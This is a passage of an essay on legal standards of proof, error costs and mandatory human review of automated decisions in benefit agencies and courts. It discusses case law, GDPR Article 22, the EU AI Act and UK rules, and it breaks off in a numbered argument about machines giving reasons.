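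American judges surveyed about reasonable doubt put the standard, on average, at near 90 percent certainty. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reviews two older surveys and adds a third. Simon and Mahan's survey, published in 1971, went to 1,200 state and federal judges, and the third who replied gave a mean of 8.9 out of 10. McCauliff's 1982 survey of federal judges found a mean of 90.3 percent. The new survey covered 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, and found a mean of 90.1 percent. The same judges put clear and convincing evidence at 73.4 percent and a preponderance at 54.4 percent. By the formula, their figure for reasonable doubt implies that a wrongful conviction is about nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and their figure for clear and convincing evidence implies a ratio of nearly three to one.

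Individual answers varied widely around the averages. Simon and Mahan's judges split roughly into thirds, with one third answering 100 percent, another 90 or 95, and the last 80. A threshold of 80 percent implies that a wrongful conviction is four times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, while 95 percent implies that it is nineteen times as bad. A judge who actually required 100 percent would almost never convict. Jurors in the same study averaged only 7.9 out of 10. The later survey used a convenience sample of judges at training conferences, and judges may not apply the same threshold at trial that they give on a questionnaire.

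Courts rarely use such numbers, but in 2004 the appeals court in Washington, D.C., relied on Simon and Mahan when it overturned a robbery finding against a juvenile. The only evidence was the victim's identification, and she had rated her certainty at seven or eight out of ten. The majority thought few judges, if any, would convict at 80 percent. The dissenting judge called the effort to quantify reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold".

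In *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2018) want courts to go further and tell jurors a percentage, which a judge could calculate from the version of Blackstone's ratio that the state's courts have endorsed. They find it odd that courts refuse to define reasonable doubt but readily approve precise ratios of guilty people acquitted to innocent people convicted. Judges may have good reasons to leave the standard vague for a jury, but an agency that buys software to flag fraud can't do the same, because somebody has to choose a threshold before the program can flag or clear anyone.

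### Certainty, accuracy and precision

DeKay showed that a 91 percent threshold may produce any ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions, not necessarily ten to one. Courts using it may even convict more innocent people than they acquit guilty ones. The ratio depends on how well the evidence separates the guilty from the innocent and on what share of defendants are guilty.

Two hypothetical courts each try 1,000 defendants, 780 of whom are guilty. Both convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 91 percent, and both estimate that probability correctly. In one court the evidence usually points clearly to guilt or innocence, while in the other the police bring many cases with thin evidence.

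| | Clear evidence | Thin evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted | 800 people, each 95 percent likely to be guilty | 400 people, each 95 percent likely to be guilty |
| Acquitted | 200 people, each 10 percent likely to be guilty | 600 people, each two-thirds likely to be guilty |
| Innocent people convicted | 40 | 20 |
| Guilty people acquitted | 20 | 400 |
| Precision | 95 percent | 95 percent |
| Accuracy | 94 percent | 58 percent |

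The court with clear evidence convicts two innocent people for every guilty person it acquits, while the court with thin evidence acquits 20 guilty people for every innocent person it convicts. Both courts have applied the same threshold correctly. DeKay concludes that thresholds are sound but that aiming for a particular ratio of errors is a mistake. To get closer to ten to one, the court with thin evidence would have to start convicting people who have a one-in-three chance of being innocent. On Blackstone's values, convicting such a person would do five times as much expected harm as acquitting them.

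The same court also shows why accuracy is a poor target. If it stopped using thresholds and convicted all 1,000 defendants, its accuracy would rise from 58 percent to 78 percent, but it would send 220 innocent people to prison instead of 20. If a wrongful acquittal counts as one unit of harm and a wrongful conviction as ten, total harm would rise from 600 units to 2,200.

Ninety percent certainty is also different from 90 percent accuracy or precision. When judges put a number on reasonable doubt, they mean certainty about a single case, while accuracy and precision describe results over many cases.

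If an agency acts only when the probability is above 90 percent, and its probabilities are well calibrated, at least 90 percent of its adverse decisions will be correct. High accuracy guarantees neither that certainty nor that precision. The system in the fraud example was 90 percent accurate, but its precision was 32 percent. A supplier who advertises a system as 90 percent accurate has therefore not shown that it comes close to the criminal standard of proof, even though judges put that standard at almost the same number.

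### Disagreement about the costs

Setting the limit this way requires someone to judge how harmful each mistake is, and most Americans do not share Blackstone's view that convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go free. Garrett and Mitchell's *Error Aversions and Due Process* reports seven studies in which more than 12,000 people said which mistake does more harm to society. Sixty-one percent called the two equally bad, 25 percent thought the wrongful conviction worse, and 14 percent thought the wrongful acquittal worse. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents chose "equally bad".

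Older surveys gave the opposite impression. The General Social Survey, a long-running national poll, has included a similar question since 1985, and about 74 percent of those who choose an answer say that convicting the innocent is worse. But the question offers only two answers, so people who think the mistakes are equally bad must pick one or decline to answer.

Taken literally, the answer "equally bad" implies a threshold of 50 percent, so most of the public would be willing to imprison people on the standard of proof that courts use in civil cases such as unpaid invoices. But survey forms don't let respondents express doubt, and some who tick "equally bad" may mean only that both mistakes are dreadful.

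In one of Garrett and Mitchell's earlier studies, people rated the seriousness of a false conviction and a false acquittal from one to six. The average ratings were 5.78 for a false conviction and 5.10 for a false acquittal, and nearly half of the people gave both the same score. A scale that stops at six cannot show that someone considers one mistake ten times as bad as the other.

The answers do predict how people vote as jurors. In a mock trial with identical evidence, 58 percent of those who most wanted to avoid false acquittals voted to convict, compared with 25 percent of those who most wanted to avoid false convictions. Garrett and Mitchell conclude that instructions about reasonable doubt alone cannot protect defendants, and suggest that courts screen out weak cases before trial and limit what evidence prosecutors may use.

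Software applies one threshold to everybody, which removes this variation between jurors but gives whoever picks the threshold much more power. In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), a case about parental rights, the US Supreme Court said that the law must set a standard of proof in advance for a whole type of proceeding, because everyone involved needs to know how the standard allocates the risk of error. By the same reasoning, a legislature or agency, not a contractor, should choose and publish the threshold for a benefit system.

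Some scholars think Blackstone's ratio is the wrong place to start. Laudan, in *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (2008), would compare two risks that the same innocent public bears: being falsely convicted of a serious crime, and becoming the victim of someone a court wrongly acquitted.

Kaplow challenges the civil standard too, arguing that lawyers have repeated the usual standards for generations without much reason, and that the 50 percent rule owes much of its appeal to being an obvious round number. Doctors decide on surgery by asking how much the operation helps people who need it and harms people who don't. They don't ask whether a disease is more likely than not, or follow a rule that ten sick patients should go untreated rather than one healthy patient have an operation.

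Kaplow says the right threshold for courts depends largely on how people behave before anyone accuses them. A lower threshold deters more wrongdoing, but it also "chills" harmless behaviour, because people avoid lawful acts that might get them into trouble. In a benefit system, a low threshold for fraud might discourage some fraudsters but also frighten some eligible people out of claiming. The simple formula leaves out both groups because they never appear in the caseload.

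Kaplow shows that a stricter standard of proof can, in plausible conditions, increase the number of false convictions. This could happen if weaker deterrence led to more crime, more investigations and more innocent suspects. Kaplow does not claim that present standards are too high or too low. An agency would also struggle to measure how many people its rules deter or frighten away. The medical comparison fits fairly well where the law regulates what someone may do in future, as with a licence, but less well where a penalty is meant to influence conduct beforehand.

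### The test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

American constitutional law also weighs costs, but it does so to decide how much procedure a person should get. A worker named Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency concluded from a questionnaire and medical reports that the disability had ended, and the payments stopped. Eldridge could get a hearing afterwards but argued that the Constitution required one first, as it did for the welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly*.

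The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to two. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, Justice Powell (1976) told courts to consider the person's interest, the risk of a mistake, the government's burden, and how much an extra safeguard would help and cost. In rough mathematical terms, a safeguard is worth having if the harm of a mistake, multiplied by how much the safeguard reduces its probability, exceeds the safeguard's cost. Powell did not reduce the test to arithmetic, and said fairness involved more than balancing budgets against claimants' interests.

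To judge the risk of a mistake, the Court needed to know roughly how often the agency was wrong. The two sides offered very different figures. Reviewers reversed 58.6 percent of the decisions that claimants took beyond the agency's own reconsideration. Among all denials, including those that nobody contested, the reversal rate was 12.2 percent. About three-quarters of those reversals came at the reconsideration stage, which typically took two months. The government arrived at 3.3 percent by leaving out the reconsideration reversals, because those claimants had got their money back fairly quickly.

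The fall from 58.6 to 12.2 percent comes mostly from changing the denominator, and the fall to 3.3 percent from dropping the quick corrections from the numerator. All three figures leave out people who wrongly lost their benefits and never appealed. They may also include as errors some decisions that were reasonable when the agency made them, because claimants could add new evidence at any stage, and 30 to 40 percent of appealed cases involved a new medical examination.

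The cost of avoiding a mistake depends on how often hearings prevent one. Suppose a hearing costs $1,000. If hearings prevent 2 wrongful terminations in every 100 cases, each mistake avoided costs $50,000, but if they prevent 20, each costs $5,000.

Powell criticised the 58.6 percent figure as an overstatement but did not base the decision on either of the lower ones. "Bare statistics rarely provide a satisfactory measure" of fairness, he wrote, and he treated reversal rates as relevant but not controlling. He relied more on the nature of the evidence. Doctors' reports can be assessed on paper, whereas welfare cases often depend on whether a witness is telling the truth. Disability benefits also did not depend on poverty, so the Court expected that a typical recipient could manage better while waiting than someone on welfare, even though the wait for a decision after a hearing exceeded a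 year. And money spent on hearings for people who would probably lose might leave less for people who deserved help.

Powell judged the procedure by "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". Justice Brennan wrote in dissent that the lender had foreclosed on the Eldridges' home, and that Eldridge, his wife and their children slept in one bed after the family lost its furniture.

### Whether the law already requires measurement

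Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluation as Due Process* that the *Mathews* test already obliges agencies to measure how often an AI system is wrong. A court or agency can't weigh the risk of an erroneous decision if nobody knows how large it is. An agency that adopts a system without testing it therefore exposes people to an unknown risk of losing their benefits, and probably violates due process. Testing before launch is not enough, because the law and the caseload change, and claimants do things that no test anticipated.

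Wisconsin's experience shows why agencies need to keep measuring a tool's error rate after they start using it. During the pandemic, the state used an AI tool to deal with a backlog of unemployment claims. The tool had learned from four million claims that people had already decided, and a senior official later said that it "made no mistakes". The state's auditors found projected weekly error rates between 5.5 and 26.8 percent over six months of use. The agency had checked the tool's accuracy during design but had no proper procedure for monitoring it afterwards, and resisted the auditors' recommendation to keep testing.

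Ho and colleagues concede that no existing legal text explicitly states a duty to evaluate. *Mathews* is also awkward for them, because the Court approved a procedure without settling its error rate and gave substantial weight to the good-faith judgement of the officials who designed it. An agency could cite the same passage to defend an untested program. But officials in 1976 had long experience of decisions by doctors and caseworkers, and an agency with a new and untested system has no comparable experience for a court to defer to.

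A fairer complaint is that agencies seldom measure the accuracy of their human staff either. If only AI needs testing, an agency may keep a bad manual process because nobody has tested it. Ho and colleagues therefore want agencies to measure how accurate existing staff are and use that as the baseline. Where no baseline exists, they would let an agency collect one while it tries out the AI. The amount of testing should also depend on the stakes. A program that digitises forms may need only spot checks, but one that decides claims should undergo field trials, tests for bias and continuing human audits.

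Measuring accuracy is feasible, at least for an agency with money and political attention. Congressional auditors tested the US tax agency's telephone helpline in the 1970s and found 87 percent of its answers correct. The agency built its own testing system in 1988, still samples calls, and reports that about nine in ten answers on tax law are right. Courts can also order agencies to measure their performance. In Missouri, understaffing made it almost impossible for some food stamp applicants to get a required interview. A federal judge found that the process, which did not use AI, was unconstitutional, and ordered the state to report its call waiting times and the share of denials that resulted from missed interviews.

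### Letting the machine decide only some cases

Once an agency has measured errors case by case, it can automate some decisions instead of all or none. Under *selective automation*, the system decides only the cases in which its confidence is high and sends the rest to people.

Suppose a system is right in 90 percent of all cases. It is confident about 70 percent of them and gets 98 percent of those right, so its accuracy on the remaining 30 percent is about 71 percent. If people decide those remaining cases instead and get 90 percent of them right, overall accuracy rises to 0.7 × 98 + 0.3 × 90, or about 96 percent. That is better than either the system alone or people deciding every case with 90 percent accuracy.

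The gain depends on people doing well on the cases that were hard for the machine, which may also be hard for them. If they get only 80 percent of those cases right, overall accuracy falls to just under 93 percent.

The approach also depends on calibration. An overconfident system keeps cases it should have handed over, and the agency won't notice this from the stated confidence alone. If the system's stated confidence on easy cases is 98 percent but its accuracy on them is 90 percent, the combined process is only 90 percent accurate and the agency has gained only speed. The system must also be able to tell easy cases from hard ones, which calibration alone doesn't ensure.

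*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) works out some of the theory for software that reads invoices and bank statements. The paper reports no experiments, but two of its points carry over to benefit claims. First, a good overall score can hide a few disastrous errors, such as reading 1,250.00 as 12,500.00, so Lonkar would set separate error limits for critical facts and not let good performance elsewhere make up for exceeding them. Second, a sample with no errors does not prove that there are none elsewhere. If an agency checks 300 confident decisions and all are right, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

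Lonkar decides which cases to send to people by weighing the risk of a machine error against the cost and limited supply of reviewers. If wrongful refusals also cost more than wrongful approvals, the machine should have to be more certain to refuse a claim than to approve one. Suppose a review costs £40, a wrongful approval £500 and a wrongful refusal £5,000, and ignore the reviewers' own mistakes. The agency should let the machine approve a claim if the chance that the claimant is ineligible is below 40/500, or 8 percent, and refuse one only if the chance that the claimant is eligible is below 40/5,000, or 0.8 percent.

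Many routine claims could pass the test for approval, but a system would have to be more than 99 percent sure before it refused anyone. To show that its automatic refusals were that reliable, the agency would need to check about 375 of them and find no mistakes. Both limits would be looser if reviewers often got these cases wrong. Still, with mistakes weighted this way, an agency might reasonably automate approvals and leave every refusal to a person.

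Wisconsin did something close to this. Its tool could clear a claim or leave it for staff, and officials said it never denied anyone benefits. Its error rate of up to 26.8 percent is therefore less alarming than it would be in a system that issued refusals, though the public still pays for wrongful approvals.

Claimants can also end up paying for wrongful payments. In Eldridge's programme, the government could try to recover money from people it later found ineligible, except some who were not at fault. A claimant who has spent the money on rent may then face a debt caused by the machine's mistake. An agency that automates only approvals would need a rule about who bears that loss. If it recovers the money from claimants, £500 underestimates the cost of a wrongful payment.

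## The case for mandatory human review

*Human review* is the examination of an automated outcome by a person who can change it. Supporters of making it mandatory think that anyone seriously affected by an automated outcome should get this review, however accurate the system is. They don't want the protection to depend on whether a review costs less than a wrongful refusal. An agency that compares these costs may decide to leave all refusals to people, but it might let the machine refuse claims alone if the machine improved or reviewers became more expensive. The idea dates back to at least 1978, when France barred its courts from basing judgments about human behaviour on automated profiles. European Union law has restricted fully automated decisions since 1995.

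### Why a person should look

A program can use only the facts it receives, as with the home care form that had no place to record an amputation. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, gives an example from employment. A clocking-in system flags a worker for repeated lateness, and a manager reviews the data before deciding whether to issue a warning. If the manager asks, they may learn that the worker was taking a parent to hospital, which the system had no way to record.

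Designers can add a field for any circumstance they foresee, so this argument depends on circumstances they fail to foresee. It also depends on how the review works, because a reviewer who sees only the file the computer used will struggle to notice what is missing from it. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) therefore tells organisations to make reviewers consider any new evidence from the person challenging the decision.

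Supporters also want someone to answer for the result. A court can ask an official why they refused a claim, and a manager can discipline an official who ignored the evidence. Nobody can discipline a program, and its developers usually know nothing about the case. A minister or agency head could take responsibility for the whole system, but they could seldom explain one refusal. However, a reviewer can become what Elish (2019) named a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a machine they barely control. Holding reviewers responsible is fair only if they have real power to change the outcome.

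Claimants also need a person to talk to. When a computer wrongly refuses them, they want to explain what happened and hear a reply. Cutting wrongful refusals from one case in ten to one in a thousand does not meet this need, because the people still wrongly refused are no better able to argue with the system. An ordinary appeal also provides a human listener, but it usually comes later and takes more effort.

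Finally, reviewers may find faults that accuracy tests miss. Suppose 200 of 100,000 applicants have an unusual kind of tenancy, and a program wrongly refuses them all. The fault lowers accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, and a test on 1,000 random cases would include about two of these applicants. A housing specialist reading the refusals might recognise the problem after a handful. Similarly, an accuracy test based on Australia's old job-seeker rules would have missed the change in the law, but an official who knew the new law could have noticed the problem. The ICO advises organisations to track how often reviewers change contested decisions, because frequent changes may point to a fault in the system.

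Reviewing a random sample of cases may be enough to find such a fault, but it doesn't help a claimant who needs to explain the facts unless their case is in the sample.

### What each kind of review costs

A public body can review cases before the decision takes effect, review them when somebody asks, or check a sample. The choice matters a lot in the earlier fraud example, where the system accused 14,000 people, of whom 9,500 were innocent. Suppose a review costs £40 and reviewers make no mistakes. Suppose also that one in five of the innocent and one in twenty of the fraudsters ask for a review if they have to request one.

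| | Cases reviewed | Cost | Innocent people cleared | Innocent people still accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision, before it takes effect | 100,000 | £4,000,000 | 9,500 | 0 |
| Every accusation, before it takes effect | 14,000 | £560,000 | 9,500 | 0 |
| Accusations that people contest | 2,125 | £85,000 | 1,900 | 7,600 |
| Random sample of accusations | 300 | £12,000 | about 204 | about 9,296 |

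Reviewing the 86,000 clearances as well as the accusations costs another £3.44 million and finds 500 fraudsters, at £6,880 each. It doesn't help innocent claimants, so people who want review to protect individuals have little reason to demand that it cover clearances.

Review on request is much cheaper than review of every accusation, mostly because it leaves mistakes uncorrected. It costs about £45 for each innocent person cleared, compared with £59 for reviewing every accusation. The 7,600 who remain accused may include people who did not understand the letter or were too ill to reply.

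People who ask for a review also have to live with the decision while they wait. Under the UK rules, an organisation must respond to a request within a month and can take two more if the case is complex. The safeguards listed in the statute do not include suspending the decision in the meantime. Someone whose benefits have stopped may lose their home in those three months.

Review before the decision takes effect avoids this problem but causes delays, mainly for new applicants. Automating approvals would spare many of them the wait.

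Sampling mainly protects future claimants. A sample of 300 accusations would show that about 68 percent were wrong, give or take five percentage points, for about 2 percent of the cost of reviewing them all. The agency could then raise its threshold or switch the system off. Reviews on request would give the agency a misleading error rate, since 89 percent of the contested accusations in the example are wrong.

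### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The best-known legal rule on the subject, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is worded as a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with significant effects. Regulators and the EU's Court of Justice treat it as a ban that applies even if nobody complains. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

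Public bodies will usually rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law. That law must contain suitable safeguards. Article 22 does not list them, but the regulation's preamble mentions human intervention. A parliament can therefore let a benefit agency decide claims by computer without breaching the article. A separate EU directive for police, prosecutors and criminal courts guarantees at least a right to human intervention when a law permits automated decisions with adverse effects.

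Article 22 applies only to "solely" automated decisions, so organisations might try to avoid it by having one produce a score and another act on it. The Court of Justice ruled on such an arrangement in December 2023. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision. If the Court had accepted this, the woman would have had little protection, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

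The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse consumer loans when the score is too low. The ruling did not make credit scoring unlawful, but it meant that SCHUFA needed one of the exceptions.

The Court's reasoning about SCHUFA's scores probably extends to public bodies. If a central fraud unit calculates a risk score and local offices nearly always stop payments to people with high scores, that score would be hard to distinguish from SCHUFA's. The ruling is less helpful where officials follow a score in, say, 70 percent of cases, because the Court did not say how strong the influence has to be.

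The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology law. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the proposal would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of circumstances in which such decisions are permitted. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change would remove a prohibition that has only limited exceptions.

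EU governments have since backed away from that part of the plan. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from April, presents a compromise that keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions. The May draft, in the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), would still loosen the contract exception by letting a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. The company would have to choose the least intrusive of equally effective automated methods. This change would matter far more to lenders and insurers than to courts or benefit agencies, which seldom decide cases under a contract.

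The amendment is not yet law. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament can begin only once its members have agreed theirs. The ban looks likely to survive, because MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that a draft from two parliamentary committees in June largely preserved the existing safeguards on automated decisions.

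### Oversight under the AI Act

The GDPR regulates the decision, while the EU's AI Act regulates the system behind it. The Act's list of "high-risk" uses includes deciding who is eligible for public benefits, examining asylum claims, and helping judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case. Software that only does a court's routine administration is not on the list.

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

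An agency could comply with Article 14 of the EU AI Act without reviewing every case, by assigning a trained official to watch the system and intervene when something looks wrong. The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera with a database. In general, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can relax this for policing, border control and asylum.

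Public bodies now have longer to comply with the Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, has moved the start date for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if they are substantially modified, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefit agency already using a high-risk system may therefore have more than three and a half years before Article 14 binds it.

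### The UK's move from a ban to safeguards

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after it left the EU, including the ban on making significant decisions by computer alone. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that ban on 5 February 2026, and organisations may now generally make such decisions if they provide safeguards. According to the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy, the ICO describes this as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

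Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Either the person must give explicit consent, or there must be a substantial public interest and the decision must be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. An agency that automated disability benefit decisions would have to meet these conditions because those decisions depend on medical evidence, and it probably could if it had clear statutory authority.

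For every fully automated significant decision, the organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Under the old rule, an agency without a legal exception had to involve a human before it decided, but the new rule lets it wait until someone objects, which moves the burden to the claimant.

The Act lets the police withhold these safeguards where, for example, telling a suspect about a decision would prejudice an investigation. But they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. A suspect who does not know about the decision cannot ask for a review, so Parliament has made review compulsory in these cases.

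The intelligence services face a weaker test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process offers no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". It seems, then, that a decision would not count as entirely automated if an officer had that opportunity but never used it.

For most other organisations, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define this phrase, but ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that say which cases qualify. The Act requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict someone's characteristics or behaviour. The ICO is cautious about profiling because it is often so complex that a reviewer has trouble explaining or challenging its results.

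The ICO's draft guidance sets out what meaningful involvement requires:

- The person reviews the decision at a point when they can still affect the outcome.
- They have the ability, discretion and authority to change it.
- They have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks.
- They take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria in every case, before the organisation applies the decision to the person. Someone who only designed the system or entered the data does not count as a reviewer, and spot checks do not count as review of the cases they leave out. The organisation should also record how the reviewer was involved.

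A review on request comes after the decision. The ICO calls it "human intervention" to distinguish it from human involvement in making the decision, but expects much the same of the reviewer as of a person involved in the decision. A fully automated decision remains fully automated even if the organisation offers a good review afterwards.

The ICO's draft guidance could leave a large gap, because it says that a system is not making a decision when it applies a simple rule already set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. A program that stopped someone's benefits after three missed appointments might fit that description. Yet the ICO also lists refusing a benefit as a typical decision with legal effect, and the facts behind a missed appointment may call for judgement that a fixed rule excludes. The final guidance would be more useful if the ICO settled this point.

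The ICO says in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) that its draft guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026.

### Rules for North American agencies

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which set rules on AI for US federal agencies. Under it, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects on someone's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who operate them and arrange suitable human oversight. Affected people should have access to timely human review and an appeal where appropriate.

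An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements with a written justification. The memorandum also omits the right to opt out of AI that the same office proposed in 2023. It does not cover many of the decisions discussed here, including those made by courts and by state programmes such as Michigan's unemployment system.

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires more human involvement in decisions with more serious effects. A federal department fills in a questionnaire that places its system at one of four levels. At the first level, the effects on people are usually brief and reversible, while at the fourth they are irreversible. The system can decide alone at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones.

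This is close to what a cost-based approach would recommend, with reversibility used as a proxy for how serious a mistake would be. Departments would not need to assign staff to review trivial decisions. However, departments assess their own systems, and a department with a long backlog has a reason to choose answers that keep its system at level two.

### Judges and court staff

International guidance for courts is stricter than the rules for agencies, because it generally rejects letting a machine decide a case and having a person check complaints. The AI Act's preamble states that AI may support judges but that a human must make the final decision. UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (December 2025) likewise treats AI as an aid to judges, who remain responsible for the decision.

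Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, went further in a 2025 report to the General Assembly, *AI in judicial systems*. She is an independent expert appointed by the UN Human Rights Council, and she argues that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal includes access to a human judge. She also says judges should control whether and how their courts adopt AI. Judges who depend on a program chosen by the government, or on a company's undisclosed methods, may be less independent even if they make the final decision in every case.

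In 2025, the Kerala High Court in India adopted a policy that bars its district courts from using AI to reach any finding, order or judgment. The courts may use approved tools for tasks such as translation, but a person must check the results, and the courts must record each use. The ban is easier to enforce than a rule that allows AI drafts if a judge reviews them, because an inspector doesn't have to work out how carefully the judge read the draft. But the ban also gives up the time that drafting tools might save, which is a significant loss given India's backlog of cases.

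### What the rules leave out

All these rules concern the process, and none sets a minimum accuracy. The AI Act comes closest. It requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and developers to state that level in the instructions, but neither it nor the ICO's draft gives a figure. A single number would make little sense across such different decisions, for the reasons that cost-based theorists give. But under these rules, an agency could meet the ICO's test of meaningful involvement with a system that is wrong 40 percent of the time, while an agency with a nearly perfect system that decides alone would still need an exception or safeguards.

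The rules also give little guidance on how long a review should take. The ICO's criteria cover the reviewer's authority, training and information, but not time. Article 26 of the AI Act mentions only "support". In the fraud example, spending 20 minutes on each of the 14,000 accusations would take about 4,700 hours a year, or three full-time reviewers. If the agency hired only one, they would have about seven minutes per case, which could be too little to read a medical file even with full authority and excellent training.

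The ICO tells organisations to record how the human reviewer was involved, which is less demanding than requiring the reviewer to explain why they agreed. An organisation that read the guidance carelessly could conclude that a ticked box was enough. A sentence about the evidence in the case takes longer to write, but it gives an appeal judge something to test.

### Whether a signature is enough

The obvious objection to mandatory review is that an organisation can comply by paying someone to sign whatever the computer produces. Claimants would then be no safer, and the signature might make a bad decision look legitimate. Green (2022) argues that people cannot do the checking these policies expect, even when they try.

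Some organisations seem to overstate how much people are involved in their automated decisions. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. According to Inside Privacy, many described their tools as support for human decisions, but the regulator's evidence suggested that often nobody was meaningfully involved. The employers volunteered to take part, so they may well have been more careful than average. The ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) also cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

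Regulators anticipated the objection that human review can become a formality, and they do not count a signature alone as review. European data protection authorities stated in guidelines on Article 22 that oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) explains that the ICO takes the same position. If reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, the law may treat their decisions as solely automated. Reviewers must also be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. A caseworker who has a target of 60 cases a day and must write a report for each disagreement does not have that confidence, even with formal authority to override.

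This answer is sound in law but difficult to apply, because reviewers may agree with a system often either because it is usually right or because they are careless. If 98 percent of a system's refusals are correct, a careful reviewer will agree with about 98 percent of them, and so will a careless one who agrees with nearly everything. A regulator needs to know how often the system is right to interpret the rate of agreement.

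If reviewers in the fraud example upheld 95 percent of the accusations, they would confirm 13,300, of which at least 8,800 would be false. Anyone who knew the system's precision could see that the review was failing. The agency could estimate that precision by having independent experts examine a random sample of accusations without seeing the conclusions of the system or the first reviewer. Sampling cannot replace individual review, but without it nobody can easily tell whether reviewers are actually checking the accusations.

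The legal consequences of a token human review now differ between the EU and the UK. In the EU, the decision still counts as solely automated, so it is unlawful unless an exception applies. In the UK, the organisation may usually automate the decision, but it breaks the law if it doesn't offer the required safeguards. A British agency therefore has less reason to pretend that a person decided. It can admit that the process is automated and tell people how to challenge the result, which may serve them better than a token review.

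## The case for keeping legal judgement human at any accuracy

Mandatory review lets a machine decide first, as long as a person can change the result. Some legal scholars go further and want a person to make certain decisions from the start, even if a machine would get 99 percent of them right and the person would get fewer right. Their objection does not depend on the machine making mistakes, so greater accuracy would not resolve it.

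In *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, Hasday (2025) tests this kind of objection on baseball. Human umpires miscall about 8 percent of balls and strikes. Even critics of the automated system used in the top minor league concede that it is more accurate, but some would still rather accept the missed calls. Tradition is a good enough reason for a sport to accept mistakes, but a court needs a stronger one because its mistakes can send people to prison.

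In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) looked for a defence of human judges that does not depend on who makes fewer mistakes. People often defend human judges by saying that they catch disastrous errors that machines miss. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson found this plausible at the time but expected it to become less convincing as the technology improved.

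For some decisions it is also unclear what a mistake would be. Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, point out that a court can be right or wrong about whether someone committed a crime, but that there is not necessarily a correct length for the sentence, which depends on what punishment is for. A supplier's claim of 99 percent accuracy at sentencing would probably mean only that the program matched what earlier judges had done.

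The need for value judgements in legal decisions does not alone show that a person should decide each case. A legislature could choose how much weight to give to reoffending, remorse and harm to the victim, and a program could then apply those weights to everyone. People would still make the value judgement, but only once and in advance. Defenders of human judges have to explain why someone should make it afresh for each defendant.

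### Giving the real reasons

One explanation starts from what a court owes the people it decides against:

1. A court that punishes someone or refuses them something owes them reasons.
2. Those reasons must be the ones that actually led to the decision, or the person has nothing real to argue with.
3. A machine learning system cannot give such reasons, because the explanation it produces may have little to do with how it reached the result.
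4. So it cannot give people what a court owes them, however often the result is right.

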